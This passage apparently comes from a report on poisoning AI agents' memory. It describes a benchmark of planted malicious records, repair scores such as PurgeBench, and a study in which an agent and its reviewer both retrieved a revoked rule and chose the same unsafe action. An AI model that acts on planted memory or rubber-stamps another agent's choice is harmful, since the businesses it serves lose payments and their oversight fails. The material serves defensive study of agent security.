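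The benchmark has 310 such cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Each case first tests whether the malicious content enters the memory. Two copies of the poisoned memory then serve for separate tests, one of whether the content causes harm later and one of whether the agent can repair the memory. The request for a repair does not identify the bad record. On average, the agents saved the malicious content in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. The repairs had these results:

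| Result | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious content removed | 86.3% |
| Every required good memory kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

Counting only removed poison would therefore make the repairs look far better than they were. The results also depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the agent OpenClaw achieved both aims in 93% of cases and the agent Hermes in 24%. A company should copy the memory before any repair and compare the copy with the repaired version.

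PurgeBench, a benchmark by the developers of *memorywire* (2026), a common format for agent memory operations, combines these aims in one score:

recovery score = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

The harmonic mean of two numbers *a* and *b* is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), so it is zero if either is zero. Doing nothing removes no poison and erasing everything keeps no useful memory, so both score zero. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted facts sounded plausible. The developers found that provenance and rollback worked best.

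### Checks that miss the same attack

Companies often put several checks in a row and assume that each catches part of what the others miss. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect 1% to get past both. But the correct calculation is:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses when A has missed

The second factor is 10% only if the checks fail independently. If both read the same persuasive email, an attack that gets past one is likely to get past the other. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same attacks, and 10% get through.

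Shen and colleagues measured this with one agent that chose an action and another that reviewed the case. The reviewer received a separately worded question and never saw the first agent's proposal. But both agents searched the same memory, and both retrieved the revoked rule in all 810 runs.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| First agent chose the unsafe action | 43.7% |
| Reviewer chose it | 44.2% |
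| Both would choose it if their errors were independent | 19.3% |
| Both actually chose it | 42.1% |

When the first agent was wrong, the reviewer made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs, partly because it could also retrieve the first agent's saved decision. Without that record, it still agreed in 82% of the runs where the first agent was wrong. The shared memory may not explain all of this agreement, because both agents also faced the same scenario, and some scenarios misled models more often than others.

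A second judge that reads the fraudulent email may therefore add little protection to a payment. Checking against the supplier register, or calling the number already on file, relies on evidence that the email's sender doesn't control. A company should run all its checks on the same attacks and count how many attacks get past every check.
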